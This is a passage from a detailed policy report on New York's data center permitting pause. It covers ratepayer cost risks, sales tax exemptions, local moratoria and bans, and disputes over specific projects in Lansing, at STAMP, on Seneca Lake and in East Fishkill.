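In an insurance pool, every data center would presumably pay in, and the pool would cover the unpaid cost when one of them left. This would work well if companies failed one at a time, for unrelated reasons. But a slump in AI spending could make many of them cancel at once, and the pool would have to cover all their unpaid costs at the same time. A pool also makes stable companies subsidize risky ones, unless the risky ones pay more.

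The deadline for the working group was September 12. By early December, no reports had emerged that DPS had formed the group or decided on the fund, although DPS could have started work without announcing it.

### A customer who leaves after five years

Suppose a utility spends $300 million on upgrades for a 300 MW data center and plans to recover the money from the data center over 20 years. Ignoring interest, that is $15 million a year. If the data center closes after five years, it will have paid $75 million, and the utility will still have $225 million to recover.

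The table shows how an upfront contribution would change the result, assuming that nobody else needs the equipment and that the PSC lets the utility recover the full cost.

| Paid upfront | Total paid by the data center | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75 million | $225 million |
| $150 million | $187.5 million | $112.5 million |
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing |

In the middle row, the data center pays half at the start and owes the rest in installments of $7.5 million a year, so it has paid another $37.5 million by the time it leaves.

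The cost to other customers would be higher, because utilities also earn a return on money they haven't yet recovered. At 8 percent a year on the declining balance, the return would add $144 million over the remaining 15 years. With no upfront payment, other customers would owe $369 million, more than the original cost of the upgrade.

Even that cost would be modest per household at a large utility. If 1.5 million customers shared it equally, each would pay about $22 in the first year after the closure and less each year after that. At a utility with 50,000 customers, each would pay $660 that first year. One failed project would therefore be a minor problem for a large utility but a severe one for a small utility, though ten failures at once would hurt the large utility too.

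Other ratepayers would pay a smaller share if a new customer took over the site, or if the PSC decided the utility had built carelessly and made the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss.

A long-term contract could protect customers as well as an upfront payment does by making the data center pay the remaining $225 million when it leaves, provided the company still has the money. A developer may have set up a separate company for this one project, with few assets besides the building, so the utility would want a guarantee from the parent company or a bank. Paying everything upfront removes that risk, but it ties up a lot of the developer's money, and it would be unfair if other customers later used the same equipment for free. The PSC could address the unfairness by refunding part of the payment as those customers joined.

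### The sales tax exemptions

Tax breaks also shift part of the cost of data centers onto the public, though not through electricity bills. New York has exempted "internet data centers" from sales tax on equipment since 2000, when Governor George Pataki wanted to attract companies that hosted websites. The state expected to lose $9 million a year. In 2026 the tax department put the cost at $12 million, according to GovTech's *Dial-Up Era Tax Break Could Cost New York on Data Centers*, a reprint of a Syracuse.com report.

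The cost could soon be much higher. TeraWulf, which is expanding a data center in Niagara County, told the county in February that it would not pay sales tax on the equipment. It has sold $3.2 billion in bonds to fund part of the work. If it spent all of that on taxable equipment, the state's 4 percent tax would come to $128 million, more than ten times the official yearly estimate. The county's 4 percent tax would come to the same amount, and the county collects only about $100 million a year in sales tax. These are upper limits for the bond money, since some of it will go to labor and other things that aren't taxable in the same way.

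TeraWulf may not qualify for the exemption. Guidance from 2014 describes it as meant for centers that keep customers' web pages online, and a building full of AI chips doesn't seem to fit that description. TeraWulf argues that the exemption applies at any scale. The tax department won't discuss individual companies, so Niagara County hired lawyers to investigate and authorized them to sue.

Local industrial development agencies negotiate separate exemptions project by project. State law lets them waive the state's share of the sales tax as well as the local share. Genesee County's agency has tentatively offered the developer Stream Data Centers an exemption worth $1.4 billion. Reinvent Albany's *Support for Gov. Hochul’s Commitment to Pass Law Banning IDA Sales Tax* (2026) objects that local officials can give away state money without answering to state taxpayers. The watchdog group has a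 point, since county officials who gain a new taxpayer have little reason to worry about the state's lost revenue.

Ohio's experience also suggests that New York's $12 million estimate could prove too low. Ohio officials projected that their data center exemption would cost $136 million in 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar's *Ohio suspends data center tax breaks after losing $1.5 billion in revenue*. CBS News reported that this was partly because companies' use of the exemption grew faster than forecast. Ohio has far more large data centers than New York, so the size of its loss doesn't predict New York's.

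Hochul can't end these exemptions by executive order because the Legislature wrote them into law. A bill to repeal the 2000 exemption has been in committee since February 25 (BillTrack50, 2026). Hochul plans to push her own legislation in 2027, and on July 20 she confirmed that it would also cover deals with local agencies. "There should not be any tax breaks," she said (French, 2026, *Hochul goes after tax incentives for data centers*).

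Reinvent Albany prefers a broader bill that would also end property tax breaks and cheap public hydropower for data centers. It says several existing centers get power at about a sixth of the rate the average New Yorker pays. If the state wants data centers to pay their full share of grid costs, the hydropower discount seems at least as relevant as the sales tax, but Hochul's reported remarks were about taxes.

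There is a reasonable case against repealing the tax exemption for data center equipment. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, points out that states have traditionally exempted the machinery businesses use to produce goods and services. Otherwise, the tax on the machinery becomes part of the product's price, and customers pay tax on that too. This is a good reason to treat servers like factory equipment, but it's less persuasive for New York's budget when a data center's customers live elsewhere, because New York generally can't tax those sales and might collect nothing on either the equipment or the sales.

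Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to deals that local agencies have already approved. Ohio's suspension applies only to new applicants. If New York did the same, a developer whose exemption was final before the repeal could keep it, so companies have a reason to close their deals before the Legislature votes.

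## What towns can do, and what they had done before the order

A New York town can block data centers without the state's help. It can pass a moratorium, which freezes approvals for a set period, or change its zoning to ban them. By the time Hochul signed the order, about 15 municipalities had done one or the other.

That number comes from a summer count by the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research group in Albany. It found 17 municipalities with moratoria or permanent restrictions. The institute's article also covers votes by East Greenbush on July 15 and Brookhaven on July 16. If the count includes both, 15 municipalities had acted before the order. The true number could be higher, because small towns' laws are easy to miss. For example, an April inventory, *New York Moratoria* (2026), listed none in force, although North Tonawanda had adopted a two-year freeze in July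 2024.

The table lists nine municipalities that acted before July 14. Most of the details come from the institute's count and its earlier *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

| Municipality (county) | Adopted | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dryden (Tompkins) | July 2024 | 18 months, then a permanent ban in February 2026 | A proposed computing site in Freeville |
| North Tonawanda (Niagara) | July 2024 | Two years, extended by a year in June 2026 | Plans to turn a cryptocurrency mine into a data center |
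| Lysander (Onondaga) | May 7, 2026 | Six months | A 300 MW proposal |
| Oneonta, town (Otsego) | May 2026 | One year | A request to rezone about 150 acres of farmland |
| Perth (Fulton) | June 4, 2026 | One year | Energy use and local control |
| Bethlehem (Albany) | June 24, 2026 | One year | Not reported |
| East Fishkill (Dutchess) | June 25, 2026 | Three years | A 1,000 MW proposal |
| Clay (Onondaga) | Late June 2026 | One year | Growth around Micron's chip campus |
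| Allegany, town (Cattaraugus) | June 2026 | Permanent ban | Energy use and loss of farmland |

The institute dates Perth's vote to June 2025 but lists it among developments since May 2026, so the year is almost certainly a misprint. Winfield, Scipio and Mount Morris also drafted moratoriums, but it is unclear whether they adopted them before the order.

Eight of the nine adopted or extended a restriction in May or June 2026, as the statewide campaign peaked, but they weren't necessarily following the state's lead. The Town of Lockport scheduled a July 8 hearing on an 18-month freeze, and its supervisor, Mark Crocker, said, "We weren't aware that the state was working on that," according to CNHI's *Town of Lockport to hold hearings on data centers, utility-scale battery storage*.

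At least five of the nine were reacting to a particular project. In Lysander, more than 350 residents came to the meeting where the board voted. East Fishkill's freeze may target a project that is no longer planned. WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026) reports that the project had already disappeared from NYISO's queue, though the Rockefeller Institute still listed it in July.

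None of the published accounts gives a megawatt threshold for any of the nine, and several describe a freeze on all data centers. Oneonta's draft did exempt low-power uses. The law firm Cuddy & Feder, in *Data Centers in New York*, complains that many local moratoria cover small facilities of a kind that has existed for decades. The criticism is fair, because a town worried about a 300 MW campus has little reason to stop a local company from building a server room. A size limit in the definition of a data center would exempt these small facilities.

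### How a town adopts a moratorium

A land use moratorium is a local law that temporarily suspends an owner's right to get development approvals while the community considers changing its plan or zoning, according to the New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2024). The usual steps are:

1. The town board asks its attorney to draft the law. The draft should define a data center, list the approvals that will stop, and set an end date.
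2. The board sends the draft to the town's planning board for advice and, in nearly all cases, to the county's planning agency. The county has 30 days to respond. If it objects, the town board needs a majority plus one to go ahead.
3. The town publishes a notice and holds a public hearing.
4. The board votes.
5. The town clerk certifies the law and files it with New York's Secretary of State. It can't take effect before then.

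A town can adopt a moratorium quickly. Lysander's town board authorized its attorney to start drafting a six-month moratorium on April 16 and referred the draft for review on April 24. The planning board endorsed it 5-0 three days later, and the town board held its hearing and adopted the law on May 7. The Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026) told residents to speak only for or against the pause, not about the pros and cons of data centers.

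One reason for the speed is that SEQRA's rules exempt moratoria from environmental review, though the permanent zoning that is supposed to follow isn't exempt. The Town of Enfield's draft moratorium from August (2026) lists an environmental review, a hearing, adoption and filing among the steps needed for new zoning. A board that spends most of a six-month freeze deciding what zoning it wants may not have time to enact it.

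### What makes a moratorium vulnerable in court

Courts allow moratoria to keep developers from rushing to get approvals under the old rules after a town announces stricter zoning. In a landmark decision quoted in the Department of State's training slides, a court called this rush "a race of diligence between property owners".

According to Cuddy & Feder, courts consider whether a moratorium has a reasonable, fixed length, serves a valid public purpose, addresses a burden on the public at large, and followed the proper procedure. The firm says that towns often ignore these standards and use moratoria as indefinite bans. The firm is not neutral, but its list helps identify which laws are most vulnerable to legal challenge.

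East Fishkill's three-year freeze would be the hardest to defend on length. A six-month or one-year pause is much safer, particularly if the board can show that it spent the time writing new rules. North Tonawanda's freeze will also last three years with its extension. The city can point to a major zoning update, but its mayor, Austin Tylec, said, "We do not want to become a data center city." A developer's lawyer would quote that to argue that the city had already decided and was no longer studying the issue.

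A town can reduce the risk by letting owners seek an exemption. The Town of York's *Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026), a twelve-month freeze, lets them apply for a use variance, which is permission to use land in a way the law otherwise forbids. The easiest precaution is to follow the required procedure. New York courts have annulled zoning changes because a town did not first refer them to the county.

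A permanent ban can be easier to defend than a very long moratorium, because the town doesn't have to claim that it is still deciding. The New York Department of State's *Hot Button Land Uses* (2023) advises that towns may use zoning to ban most non-residential uses if their comprehensive plan, which sets out how the town wants to develop, supports it. Dryden already has its own precedent from 2014, when the state's highest court upheld the town's zoning ban on gas drilling even though the state regulates drilling.

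Dryden banned data centers by adding definitions of data centers and cryptocurrency mines to its zoning code and leaving both off the list of allowed uses. Its deputy supervisor, Dan Lamb, called Dryden the first town in New York to ban them, according to the local public radio station WSKG (2026).

### Lansing, from a failed moratorium to a disputed ban

Lansing, next door to Dryden, took much longer to reach the same kind of vote, and by early December it was still unclear whether the vote counted. In August 2025, TeraWulf proposed a data center at a former coal plant on Cayuga Lake. The town was rewriting its zoning to match its comprehensive plan and had drafted Local Law No. 7 of 2025, a 365-day moratorium on all large development.

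Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium* reports that most speakers at a September hearing treated the town's proposed moratorium as a referendum on TeraWulf. Todd Brewer, who leads the local building trades council, said a freeze would hurt workers and cripple the area's economic future. Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing officials defend proposed construction pause* quotes board member Joseph Wetmore, who made the standard argument for a pause when he wrote that developers knew new zoning was coming and had "every incentive to rush projects forward under the current code".

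WSKG's *Town of Lansing lawyers up amid zoning moratorium debate* (2025) reports that the Town of Lansing hired outside lawyers in October 2025 in case someone sued. TeraWulf argued that New York precedent didn't support the moratorium. A supporter of the moratorium replied, in the town's *Comments received 10.15.2025* (2025), that the town could also be sued for not adopting one, if it allowed large projects that contradicted its own plan.

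On November 5 the board voted 3-2 to keep considering the proposal. TeraWulf then threatened legal action against Wetmore and the town supervisor, Ruth Groff, over their posts on a community email list, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025). Two weeks after the first vote, the board voted unanimously, without discussion, to withdraw the proposal, Tompkins Weekly reported in *Town of Lansing drops proposed moratorium on large-scale development*. The timing suggests that the threat influenced the decision, but the board gave no explanation at the vote.

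Wetmore's fear came true within weeks. In December the town's zoning board of appeals ruled 3-2 that a data center could count as "general processing", an old zoning category already allowed in the town's industrial district. *TeraWulf data center clears zoning hurdle in Lansing* (2025) notes that the ruling overturned an earlier interpretation and let TeraWulf submit a site plan. Residents challenged the ruling in court, arguing in FLX Strong's *Verified Petition* (2026) that the board had stretched the category to cover "anything" a business might process.

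Hochul's order, which she presented as a temporary pause, restarted the debate in Lansing. It didn't pause the town's own review, so Lansing faced spending money and staff time on a project whose state requirements might change before the review ended. According to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026), the order was the immediate reason for a special meeting on September 29, when the board told its attorney to draft a permanent ban.

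Lansing's draft copied Dryden's method. It also closed the loophole by limiting "general processing" to the physical treatment of materials (*Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing*, 2026). The county's planners found that the change would have no significant effect on other communities, and the town's planning board took no side. Forty-eight people signed up to speak at the November 17 hearing, where some of the audience booed the ban's opponents.

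The town board voted 3-2 for the ban the next evening. Judy Drake and Christine Montague voted no because they preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations. Laurie Hemmings voted yes but said the town should wait for more information and for state rules, which seems to support a moratorium more than a ban.

Lansing's 3–2 vote for a data center ban may not be enough to pass it. Under state law, a zoning change needs three-quarters of the board, or four votes on a five-member board, if the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land sign a written protest. TeraWulf delivered a protest at the hearing and said its signers owned more than 20 percent, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). The town was still checking the protest after the vote, and *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) described the question as unresolved on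 December 2.

Opponents of the data center call the protest rule undemocratic. "Land does not vote, people do," said Ben Basem of FLX Strong in a press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026). The rule makes more sense when a town rezones a few parcels and their owners object. With a townwide ban, every acre counts as affected, so a few large landowners can raise the number of board votes needed to pass it. They can't veto the ban, because four board members could still pass it.

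If the protest is valid, the obvious fallback is a moratorium. Both members who voted no said they would prefer a pause, so a moratorium could plausibly pass 5-0. Lansing would then be back where it was in September 2025, except that TeraWulf now has an application under review. That application doesn't necessarily protect the company, because New York courts generally apply the zoning in force when they decide a case, unless the owner has already built substantially under a valid permit or the town delayed in bad faith.

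### What the order changed for towns

The order did not change towns' legal powers, but a town board has less reason to rush its own review while DEC is holding a project's permit application.

The order gives no extra time to a town facing a project outside its scope. York, a rural town in Livingston County, called the order "very limited" in a document printed with its *Proposed Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026) and noted that Hochul had not signed the Legislature's bill.

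Other towns continued to adopt moratoriums after the state order. East Greenbush adopted a six-month moratorium the day after Hochul signed it, and Brookhaven, on Long Island, adopted an 18-month one a day later. Brookhaven's supervisor, Dan Panico, compared his town's freeze with the state's, saying, "We are only six months more than that," according to Fire Island News' *Brookhaven approves 18-month data center moratorium after marathon hearing*. In late August, Orangetown froze new applications for six months but exempted DataBank's pending expansion, according to Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Passes Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026).

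Town boards should compare their own end dates with the state's. Lysander's freeze was due to end in November 2026 unless the board extended it, and East Greenbush's will end in January 2027. DPS is unlikely to finish its study before the second half of 2027. A town that wants to base its zoning on the state's findings therefore needs a freeze of at least a year, and probably longer. East Fishkill's freeze, by contrast, could continue well after DEC starts issuing permits again.

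### The Community Investment Framework

Hochul's order gave Empire State Development until September 12 to publish a Community Investment Framework, a guide for towns negotiating with developers. According to the Rockefeller Institute's summary, the framework must explain how to set up a community fund that data center companies pay into. Towns could use the money, for example, to lower energy bills or pay for childcare, schools and public works. The framework must also cover local hiring, apprenticeships, prevailing wages (the standard local pay for a trade) and agreements with construction unions. Its recommendations on reporting are meant to help residents see a project's economic figures.

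It is unclear whether the agency met its deadline. The October 2 article on Lansing, published almost three weeks after that deadline, still described the framework as something the state had told the agency to develop. A town in negotiations should ask Empire State Development for the framework directly, and shouldn't delay its own decisions on the assumption that the framework will be useful.

Even a good framework would only be advisory. A developer can refuse to pay, and the order sets no minimum contribution, whereas the Act would create a mandatory program. A town's bargaining power comes from its ability to reject a project. Dryden could demand a great deal from a company that wanted it to change its zoning, but a town whose code already allows data centers has much less leverage.

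The framework may recommend that developers invest in local power lines or wastewater plants. If the data center itself needs the upgrade, the town should count it as the developer's business expense rather than a gift. The town should also compare any offer with the tax breaks the project is getting. A fund of $2 million a year is less generous than it sounds if the county's development agency has waived far more than that in taxes.

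Wetmore doubted that negotiated benefits could make up for lasting changes to residents' surroundings. Money can help with some harms, such as higher bills, but it doesn't make a noisy site quieter. A town should settle the limits on noise and water use before it negotiates payments.

### Are volunteer boards outmatched?

Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit that opposes the Lansing project, said that "volunteer planning board appointees" shouldn't have to defend their towns against billionaires and their law firms. "We need state-level intervention," she said, according to News From The States. Panico said the planning staff was already stretched by its caseload. Wetmore questioned whether Lansing could enforce conditions on a data center over the years, and said he didn't want the town to become "the test case for these new technologies".

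Lansing's planning board, which would review the applications, told the town board in a November 10 letter that it was confident it could handle technically complex ones. The developer in Brookhaven likewise argued that the town already had an adequate process, though a developer has an interest in saying so.

SEQRA's rules let a town charge a developer for the actual cost of reviewing an environmental impact statement, up to half a percent of a commercial project's value, which makes money less of an obstacle. For the $1 billion data center proposed in Brookhaven, the town could charge up to $5 million, enough to hire very good engineers. The charge wouldn't cover the cost of defending the town in court, though, and a large company's advantage is probably greatest when it threatens to sue. Lansing hired lawyers before it had adopted any measures.

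The record before the order suggests that town boards can stop data centers, as Lysander did in three weeks. Approving one on good terms is harder, because the board must judge noise models and cooling designs, then check for decades that the operator keeps its promises. A board that doubts it can do this may choose a ban because it is simpler. Some towns could therefore reject projects they would have accepted with better technical help.

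Local control has another weakness that expertise can't fix. The town that hosts a data center collects the property taxes, but neighboring towns share its lake and power grid. Lansing could approve a project that Dryden would reject, and Dryden's residents would have no vote on it.

The state is better placed than towns to study regional effects and set minimum standards for noise, water and power. It has no similar advantage in deciding whether a particular old coal plant should become a data center, and the people who live nearby have a stronger claim to make that choice. So far, towns have had to decide without the state's study, and possibly without its negotiating guide.

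## What the pause has meant for particular projects and their neighbors

Four proposals have drawn much of the attention since Hochul signed the order. Stream wants to build at the STAMP industrial park in Genesee County, TeraWulf in Lansing, and Vulcan on Seneca Lake. The fourth, reported at up to 1,000 MW, is in East Fishkill, Dutchess County. All four exceed 50 MW, but there is good evidence that DEC is holding applications for only Stream's.

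### STAMP

Stream U.S. Data Centers, a Texas subsidiary of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, plans a 500 MW complex in the Town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. It would cover 2.2 million square feet and cost $19 billion, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). The site is next to Tonawanda Seneca Nation territory and near the Iroquois National Wildlife Refuge, WKBW reported.

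This is Stream's second plan for the park, and it is twice as large as the first. The first was for a 250 MW data center that would have used 10,000 gallons of water a day and burned 60,000 gallons of diesel a year, according to Native News Online. A large generator gets about 14 kWh from a gallon, so that much diesel would run the whole site for a little over three hours, enough for testing but not for a long blackout. Opponents say the community rejected the first plan in 2025.

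Water is probably a smaller issue at STAMP than in Lansing. In February, Plug Power (2026), the hydrogen company that is selling Stream the land, described the new design as air-cooled and water-efficient. The electricity would come from the grid. Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) noted that Stream might get some of it as discounted hydropower.

Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, who oppose the project, say that DEC had not found Stream's applications complete when Hochul signed the order, according to Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers*. The day before she signed it, more than 30 legislators had asked DEC to hold back the project's permits, which is consistent with the allies' account because it suggests DEC had not yet issued them. WAMC reported that the order would "likely" affect the project,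 while the county's economic development agency said its lawyers were still reading the order. It is unclear which permits Stream had applied for, but if the allies are right, DEC must hold the applications until DPS finishes its study.

Stream faced other obstacles besides the order. In late May, the Town of Alabama (2026) still had only a draft of its planning board's findings on the project. The draft refers to a generic impact statement for the whole 1,243-acre park from January 2012, long before anyone was planning AI data centers of this size. The Nation's allies want the county agency to use the pause to study the effects of data centers at STAMP in particular. The request is sensible because the state's GEIS will cover a whole class of projects and may include little about one forest in Genesee County.

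There is also a dispute over who should run that kind of study. The county agency developing the park has also led the environmental review. In December 2025, residents joined the Nation in demanding that DEC take over, according to Orleans Hub's *Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation strongly oppose ‘monstrous data center’* (2025). The order didn't transfer the review to DEC.

### The land sale at STAMP

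Plug Power and Stream originally had until June 30 to close the sale. On July 13, the day before Hochul signed the order, Plug announced that the $142 million deal would go ahead but that regulatory issues had pushed the final deadline to March 31, 2027, according to WSKG's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). Industrial Info Resources reported that Stream would get the land soon and the remaining assets, including power equipment, by the end of March.

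Plug announced the new deadline before the order came out, so it's hard to blame the order alone for the delay, but Plug may well have known the order was coming. In a video posted that day, its chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, argued that New York could protect the grid and taxpayers "without slowing projects already underway". He said Stream had already committed more than $21 million. Plug had good reason to want the project to survive, since it had lost nearly $1.7 billion the year before and expected the deal to bring in more than $80 million in cash.

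DPS will probably not finish its study before the March deadline. Unless the companies move the date again, Stream will have to complete the purchase without knowing what the study will recommend or when DEC will resume work on its permits.

### What people near STAMP said

Chief Scott Logan of the Nation's Bear Clan told a hearing on March 19 that the data center and the rest of the park threatened Tonawanda culture and wildlife. He held a two-row wampum belt, which he said symbolized peace between the United States and the six Haudenosaunee nations (Rivers, 2026, *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition*). Other members of the Nation fear that the site's constant lights would harm the old-growth forest where they hunt and gather medicinal plants, according to Investigative Post. Nadine Wawrzyniec, a Genesee County resident, told WKBW that she was "in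 complete opposition".

Some speakers at the March hearing supported the project because of its construction jobs and the hundreds of millions of dollars it could bring local governments. Bridge Rauch, an organizer with the Clean Air Coalition in Buffalo, had argued in December that the region could "afford to be a little picky" about what it subsidized.

The subsidy per job has risen sharply since Stream's first plan. Native News Online put public support for that plan at $472 million, or $3.9 million per job. Stream has since asked for $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions for a project that Investigative Post said would create 120 jobs, or about $12 million per job. That ratio leaves out construction work and local revenue, but it helps explain why even people who don't live near the park object to the project.

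### TeraWulf in Lansing

Sources give different sizes for TeraWulf's project. *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus* (2025) gave 138 MW for the first phase and 400 MW for the full site, while *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) gave 150 MW. The company's November 2026 plan is for up to about 300 MW in one 332,000-square-foot building instead of four buildings. All of these figures are far above the order's threshold.

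The plans for water have changed even more. According to the opponents' press release on readMedia, TeraWulf promised in 2025 that the site would need no diesel generators and no lake water, but told the planning board on April 27, 2026, that it wanted six generators, as well as lake water for mist cooling on hot days. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* reports that by November the company was proposing a closed-loop system that would need an initial fill but would not draw on the lake for "routine cooling". That wording may not cover heat waves, but the town can settle the question by writing a limit into any approval.

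TeraWulf says the order will not stop its project. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order would affect the project, and the project's opponents wrote in November that the effect was unclear. The opponents' view is probably the most accurate, because the effect depends on whether TeraWulf needs a discretionary DEC permit.

The company might not need some of these permits. Its six generators would produce 15 MW, only 5 percent of the site's full load, so they would emit far less than a full set of backup engines. A closed-loop system could remove the need for a water withdrawal permit. But the opponents say the plans include a new power line through wetlands and the clearing of more than 40 acres of forested hillside. That work could need wetland or stormwater permits of the kind the order holds up, so the power line could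 stop the data center even if the building itself needs no DEC permits.

The order hasn't yet delayed TeraWulf much, because the company doesn't expect to submit its updated plans and technical studies until February 2027 and still needs the town's approval. The order has done more damage indirectly, by prompting the September meeting that led to Lansing's disputed 3-2 vote for a ban.

About 200 people gathered in Lansing in late summer to urge Hochul to sign the Act, and hundreds attended the November hearing on the town's ban. Renee Vogelsang of the environmental group Frack Action said that data centers would "harm our water, raise our energy costs", according to readMedia's *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (2026). Another resident, Lisa Martin, wanted a future free of mass surveillance in which "capital does not control every aspect of our lives". DPS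 can study Vogelsang's concerns, but no environmental review could resolve Martin's objection to what the computers are used for.

TeraWulf's representatives told the hearing that the town should keep judging projects individually and consider the tax revenue and community benefits, according to *Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing*. Its chairman, Paul Prager, had argued in an October letter to residents that the company had spent heavily under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits. This is a fair complaint about a town that changes its zoning during a review, although the company knew in 2025 that the town was rewriting the rules.

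### The court cases in Lansing

On November 3, two weeks before the hearing on the ban, TeraWulf's subsidiary Lake Hawkeye LLC took the town to court. It filed an Article 78 petition, the usual way to ask a New York court to review what a government body has done. *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026) reports that the petition makes two claims:

- The town did not give legally sufficient answers to at least two requests under the state's Freedom of Information Law.
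- Communications on a private email list broke the Open Meetings Law, which requires public bodies to do their business in public.

Kerri Langlais, TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted "information we believe the public is entitled to access". The town supervisor, Ruth Groff, declined to comment on the petition. She had earlier answered the complaint about the email list, saying that board members sometimes commented there but did not deliberate on agenda items and were careful not to form a quorum, according to Tompkins Weekly's *TeraWulf attorneys call for resignation of Lansing officials, withdrawal of moratorium*.

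That is the right defense if the facts support it, because the Open Meetings Law generally applies when a quorum of a public body discusses its business. A quorum of Lansing's five-member board is three, so the case may depend on who wrote to the list and when. No court had upheld TeraWulf's allegations by early December.

The petition does not challenge the ban, which the board had not yet voted on, but it could help TeraWulf fight the ban later. New York courts can void board decisions made in violation of the Open Meetings Law, so the company would have a much better case if the records showed that three members had settled the matter by email before the hearing. Harold Mills, a Lansing resident who wants the ban, told a television station at TeraWulf's December 1 open house that it bothered him to see the company trying to win residents over while it was suing their town.

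Opponents have also gone to court. In January, the local groups FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now sued over the zoning board's ruling that a data center counts as "general processing". *Groups sue Lansing zoning board over data center ruling* (2026) explains that the board's ruling allowed TeraWulf to skip the use variance process. A Tompkins County judge has let the case continue, according to 607NewsNow's *Court rules lawsuit against TeraWulf, Lansing ZBA can move forward*. If the groups win, the company could need a variance even if the landowners' protest defeats the town's ban.

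### Vulcan on Seneca Lake

Greenidge Generation, which runs a gas-fired power plant and bitcoin mine in Dresden, renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July. It began trading under the new name ten days after Hochul signed the order, and said it planned to develop the site as a data center immediately. The mine can use 107 MW generated on site, and Vulcan has asked for another 200 MW from the grid. The plant draws its cooling water from Seneca Lake.

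The company had a strong financial reason to change businesses. Its revenue fell 25 percent in 2025, to $15.2 million, and it has raised nearly $40 million for the new effort, according to Gothamist's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026).

DEC would not say whether the order covered the conversion, and Hochul's office referred questions to DEC. Lisa Perfetto, an Earthjustice lawyer, called the order's scope "a question for the governor". DEC's silence is understandable, because the order pauses applications and Vulcan had not filed one. But if Vulcan can replace its mining machines with AI servers without a new permit, DEC might never have to answer.

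Vulcan says the power plant's operations will not change and that it will keep to an agreement with the state to cut emissions. If so, the swap may need nothing new from DEC. But Vulcan would probably need new buildings or electrical equipment to use the extra 200 MW, and DEC would have to put any discretionary permits for them on hold.

Perfetto also argued that mining bitcoin isn't much different from running a data center. She meant that the harm to the neighbors would be the same, which is plausible, since the same plant would burn the same gas. But the argument could help Vulcan legally, because if the mine was already a kind of data center, replacing its computers looks less like building a new one.

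Residents and environmental groups have been trying to close the plant for about six years. "A new name doesn't mean a clean slate," said Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian. Opponents are frustrated that the pause may block the expansion but does not affect the machines already running.

### East Fishkill

It is unclear who would build the proposed Dutchess County project, how they would cool it, or whether they had applied to DEC by July 14. At its reported size of 1,000 MW, it would be twice as large as Stream's project and use more than a third of the power that NYISO expects all new large loads in the state to need by 2036, which is a reason to treat the figure cautiously. The project was already gone from NYISO's queue when the town voted for a three-year freeze on June 25.

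Hochul nevertheless went to East Fishkill to defend the moratorium. On October 6 she toured Fishkill Farms with two members of Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan, and met local farmers, business owners and advocates. *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026) reports that she said the state was still developing rules on water, electricity demand and costs to utility customers.

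The town board has done more for the farmers near the site than the governor has. A data center of this size would fall under the order if it needed a DEC permit, but the town's freeze came first and could last until June 2029. The state's pause would matter most if a developer revived the project and persuaded a court to strike down the town's freeze.

### Construction workers

Ed Nadeau of the Pipe Trades Association told Inside Climate News in June that the Legislature's proposed freeze "doesn't make any sense". "We want these jobs," he said. Gonzalez replied that data centers create few jobs for what they cost. According to the article, one data center near the New Jersey border received a $77 million subsidy and produced one permanent job.

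That doesn't really answer Nadeau. His members build and maintain these facilities, so a count of permanent employees leaves out much of their work. Gonzalez's other reply, that the state was investing in housing and that improving the grid would also create jobs, was better. But a pipefitter who trained for data centers can't be sure that replacement work will come at the right time or in the right county.

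A delay can cost workers money even if the developer builds the project later, because someone who goes without work in 2027 doesn't get that year's wages back. But a pause only takes work away on projects that were otherwise ready to start. TeraWulf was still redesigning its building, Vulcan had no application, and East Fishkill had its own freeze. Stream was closer to starting, but its local review was unfinished in late May. So the order has probably prevented little construction work at these four sites so far. That could change in 2027 if Stream gets everything it needs except its DEC permits.

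### Where the $10 billion figure came from

A widely repeated figure of $10 billion in projects stalled by the order suggests much greater damage. It appears in CRE Daily's *New York Halts $10B Data Center Pipeline With Yearlong Ban*, a July summary of reporting by the real estate publication Bisnow.

The $10 billion figure predates the order. In June, after the Legislature passed the Act, CRE Daily's *New York Data Center Moratorium Threatens $10B Pipeline* summarized an earlier Bisnow story that said the state had more than $10 billion in data centers planned, with only one under construction and most awaiting approvals. By July, this rough total for everything developers hoped to build was being used as the value of the projects Hochul had stopped.

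The Act would cover projects above 20 MW, while the order starts at 50 MW, so the total should have fallen unless every planned project was at least 50 MW. The total should also have excluded projects that needed no discretionary DEC permit and those with complete applications.

Checking the figure against actual projects makes it look even less reliable:

- Stream's project would cost $19 billion by itself, nearly twice the supposed statewide total, and the order very probably does hold it up.
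- TeraWulf's Lansing project belongs in the total only if it needs a discretionary DEC permit.
- Vulcan had raised less than half of 1 percent of $10 billion, and had no application for DEC to hold.
- East Fishkill's town board had blocked the proposal there before Hochul acted.
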